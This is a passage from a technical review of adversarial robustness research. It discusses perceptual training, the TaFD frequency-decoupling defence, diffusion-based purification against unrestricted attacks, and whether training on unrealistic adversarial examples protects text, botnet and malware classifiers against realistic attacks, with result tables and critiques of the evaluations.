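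A classifier trained only on ReColorAdv did much better against that attack (69.3%) and had 90.1% clean accuracy, but it scored zero on the combined measure. So a defender who knows which natural attack to expect loses little by training against it alone, but gets no protection from the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the adaptive attack, LPA, themselves, and it reduced their best classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. During training, that classifier measured distances with its own activations, while the test used AlexNet's, but a version trained with AlexNet's activations did no better (1.6%). Perceptual training therefore protects against several specific attacks but not against the whole set of changes it was designed for.

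The method also covers only changes that people would hardly notice. Viewers noticed all six natural attacks in the study by Fazlija and colleagues, so a classifier with strong perceptual robustness could still be vulnerable to them. A larger perceptual budget might cover these attacks, but it might also include images that no longer show the original object. Nie and colleagues later reported that DiffPure beat adversarial training by up to 36 points on unseen threats, though this comparison also left out the newer diffusion-based attacks.

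### Does resisting colour changes weaken resistance to pixel changes?

Training against both pixel and latent attacks lowered the pixel robustness of Lin and colleagues' classifier by only one point. Robustness to colour changes seems to conflict more with pixel robustness. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared existing methods that train on several attacks together. On CIFAR-100, RAMP had 25.5% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack but only 2.9% under ACE, which changes colours. MNG had 30.3% under ACE but only 4.7% under the ℓ∞ attack.

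They offer a first-order explanation. To separate the classes, a classifier's gradient $g$ must respond by at least some amount $C$ to a direction $u$ that matters for the label, so $\langle g, u\rangle \ge C$. To ignore colour, $g$ must also be at right angles to the set $V$ of colour directions. For the ℓ2 norm, the smallest possible gradients are

$$\|g\|_2 = \frac{C}{\|u\|_2} \quad\text{without the colour condition,}\qquad \|g\|_2 = \frac{C}{\mathrm{dist}(u, V)} \quad\text{with it.}$$

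Suppose $u = (3, 4)$, the first coordinate is colour and $C = 20$. The smallest gradient is (2.4, 3.2), with norm 4. A classifier that ignores colour must have gradient (0, 5), with norm 5, so a small ℓ2 perturbation can raise its loss by 25% more. If colour carried no information about the label, $u$ would have no colour component and there would be no conflict. The result shows that ignoring colour makes a classifier more vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations, but not how much more vulnerable real networks become.

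Their defence, threat-aware frequency decoupling (TaFD), tries to avoid the conflict by using different parameters for different attacks. Pixel perturbations mostly consist of fine detail, which means high spatial frequencies, whereas colour shifts vary slowly across the image. TaFD sorts the known attacks into six groups by their frequency patterns and trains a small classifier to guess the group of each incoming image. Some of the main network's layers then compute

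$$Y = \mathrm{Conv}(X) + E_k\Big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M_k \odot \mathcal{F}(X)\big)\Big),$$

where $k$ is the guessed group and $X$ holds the layer's input features. The Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$ splits the features into frequencies, the mask $M_k$ weights the frequencies that matter for that group, and the expert $E_k$ processes the result. $\mathrm{Conv}$ is an ordinary layer that every image passes through. Training minimizes the main network's loss on attacked images plus the loss of the small classifier that guesses the group.

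The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34. Mean-AT averages the training loss over all the attacks. PUAT, a 2024 method, trains on unrestricted examples from a GAN. GPGD is an on-manifold attack.

| Attack | Mean-AT | PUAT | TaFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 79.3% | 93.5% |
| ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 19.5% | 25.5% | 33.3% |
| ℓ2 | 50.7% | 54.3% | 51.0% |
| ACE | 59.8% | 1.2% | 67.5% |
| StAdv | 40.6% | 3.6% | 41.1% |
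| GPGD | 69.0% | 31.5% | 75.3% |
| Average of the five attacks | 47.9% | 23.2% | 53.6% |

TaFD keeps clean accuracy high and improves on Mean-AT under every attack, but an attacker would choose the ℓ∞ attack, which reduces accuracy to 33.3%. The PGD-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy at the same budget on RobustBench. Xie and colleagues highlight a gain of about 11 points in average accuracy under attack, but that is the largest in any of their settings. With five attacks, the lead over the next best method ranged from 4.3 to 10.7 points.

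More than half of the accuracy gain came from giving each group its own parameters, and the rest came from the frequency masks. In a test on CIFAR-100 with seven attacks, average accuracy was 26.0% without sorting, 29.4% with sorting but no frequency processing, and 31.9% with both.

TaFD and Mean-AT were also trained on every type of attack in the table, so their results don't measure robustness to unfamiliar ones. Xie and colleagues trained PUAT by its original procedure, which did not include all of these attacks. The comparison with TaFD is therefore unfair, but PUAT's results are more informative about unseen attacks. PUAT's training on a GAN's unrestricted examples gave almost no protection against recolouring or warping.

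Xie and colleagues tried an adaptive attack designed to make TaFD both mislabel an image and sort it into the wrong group. The ℓ∞ and ReColorAdv versions fooled the sorting step almost every time, but TaFD's accuracy did not fall. One explanation they give is that the two aims push the perturbation in different directions. That is plausible, but it would also mean the attack was weaker than it could have been. A better test would attack each of the six experts separately and keep any image that fools the whole system.

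### Purifying unrestricted examples

Most purifiers target small perturbations. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, designed one for unrestricted attacks as well. Xuelong Dai had earlier led the work on AdvDiff, one of the attacks it faces. The purifier has two steps:

1. Blur the image. On ImageNet, each pixel becomes the average of its neighbours in a 3-by-5 rectangle, leaving out the pixel itself.
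2. Restore the detail with ResShift, a diffusion model that turns blurred or low-resolution images into sharp ones in 15 steps.

The idea behind purification is that an adversarial image keeps the outline of the true object, so a purifier can discard the fine detail and redraw it. Like DiffPure, ResShift starts from a noisy version of the image. But ResShift has learned to restore degraded images, so it can run its whole diffusion process, while DiffPure runs only part of one to avoid losing the object. ResShift takes about a second per ImageNet image, compared with 13 seconds for DiffPure.

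The next table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on images that each purifier has processed. The baseline for AdvDiff is accuracy on images generated without an attack. The diffusion model in the last row was further trained to restore blurred images, including attacked ones.

| Purifier | Generated images, no attack | AdvDiff | Photographs, no attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 91.5% | 24.8% | 68.2% | 59.2% |
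| Blur and ResShift | 97.8% | 42.2% | 75.3% | 65.5% |
| With extra training | 97.6% | 43.1% | 74.9% | 66.4% |

The improvement against AdvDiff is substantial, although more than half of the images still fool the classifier. The improvement against DiffAttack comes mostly from higher accuracy on clean photographs, where the new purifier starts seven points above DiffPure. It then loses 9.8 points under attack, slightly more than DiffPure's 9.1. The new purifier therefore does less damage to ordinary photographs but isn't better at removing what DiffAttack adds.

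Dai and colleagues suggest that AdvDiff's images survive older purifiers because the attack and the defence use similar diffusion models. ResShift differs from the attacker's model, so it can undo more of the attack. If that is right, an attacker could respond by generating images with ResShift, or with several models at once.

Dai and colleagues' adaptive tests don't cover natural attacks. The adaptive attacks they describe all have a pixel budget, and the AdvDiff and DiffAttack images seem to come from attacks on the classifier without its purifier. The pixel tests are also incomplete, because the attacker takes gradients through ResShift but not through the blur, where the implementation blocks them. This is a form of gradient masking, though Dai and colleagues present it as a strength. The blur averages neighbouring pixels, so any attacker could supply its simple gradient and use BPDA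 to handle the rounding that follows. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 69.8% under ordinary PGD and 66.9% under the adaptive version, a small difference that the blocked gradient could explain.

The results therefore support a limited claim about attackers who ignore the purifier. Dai and colleagues accept that the defence remains weaker against unrestricted examples than against pixel attacks, and recommend using the purified images mainly to detect an attack.

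### When an adversarial example has to work in the real world

Whether an adversarial image is realistic is partly subjective, but in other fields an unrealistic example may be useless. A modified computer virus must still run, and altered network traffic must still follow the network's rules. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training a classifier on unrealistic examples, which take less computation to generate, protects it from realistic ones.

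They studied three tasks. For text, the unrealistic attack changes single letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic attack, TextFooler, swaps words for synonyms. For traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), PGD changes the features freely, while FENCE preserves the links between them, such as the link between packets and bytes. For malware, PGD changes the features, while AIMED modifies the program file and checks in a sandbox that it still works.

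| Task and realistic attack | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, TextFooler | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics, TextFooler | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot), FENCE | 84.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic (Virut), FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
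| Malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Unrealistic examples gave complete protection with botnets, a little with text and almost none with malware. Using four times as many left the text and malware results about the same. Unrealistic examples are appealing because they are much faster to make. PGD needs 0.002 seconds for a malware example, while AIMED needs 45 seconds.

Clean accuracy mostly changed little. Training on letter changes lowered it by four points on the tweets and almost not at all on the other two text datasets, and malware accuracy stayed at about 91%. The botnet detectors' AUC fell by at most 1.2 points with PGD training, but by 8 points on Virut with FENCE training. The perfect scores in the table cover only attacked botnet traffic, so a detector that flagged everything would also get them. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so false alarms could have risen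 even where AUC barely changed.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the directions in which the two kinds of attack move an example. The average cosine between the two directions was about 0.9 for text and between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for malware. They also compared how far the attacks move an example, divided by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants. For malware, this ratio averaged 0.02 for PGD and 42 for AIMED.

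This explains the failure on malware better than it explains the difference between text and botnets, where the directions agree about equally well. On two of the botnet datasets, FENCE also moved examples about four times as far as PGD, yet PGD training worked perfectly. The better explanation for botnets is that both attacks mainly exploit the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For text, synonym swaps reach a wider range of examples than letter changes do. The malware average of 42 is also doubtful, because the published table lists a standard deviation of zero for AIMED and 629 for another attack, and these values appear to be in the wrong rows. If the 629 belongs to AIMED, a few extreme files dominate its average.

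The malware test has another weakness as evidence about transfer. The detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees with no usable gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues made the PGD examples on a separate undefended neural network. Training on these examples may have failed to protect the detector partly because they exploited the neural network's weaknesses instead of the detector's. But training on examples from MoEvA2, an attack that needs no gradient, gave no better protection, even when the examples met the known constraints on the features. Meeting those constraints did not guarantee that a working program could produce the examples.
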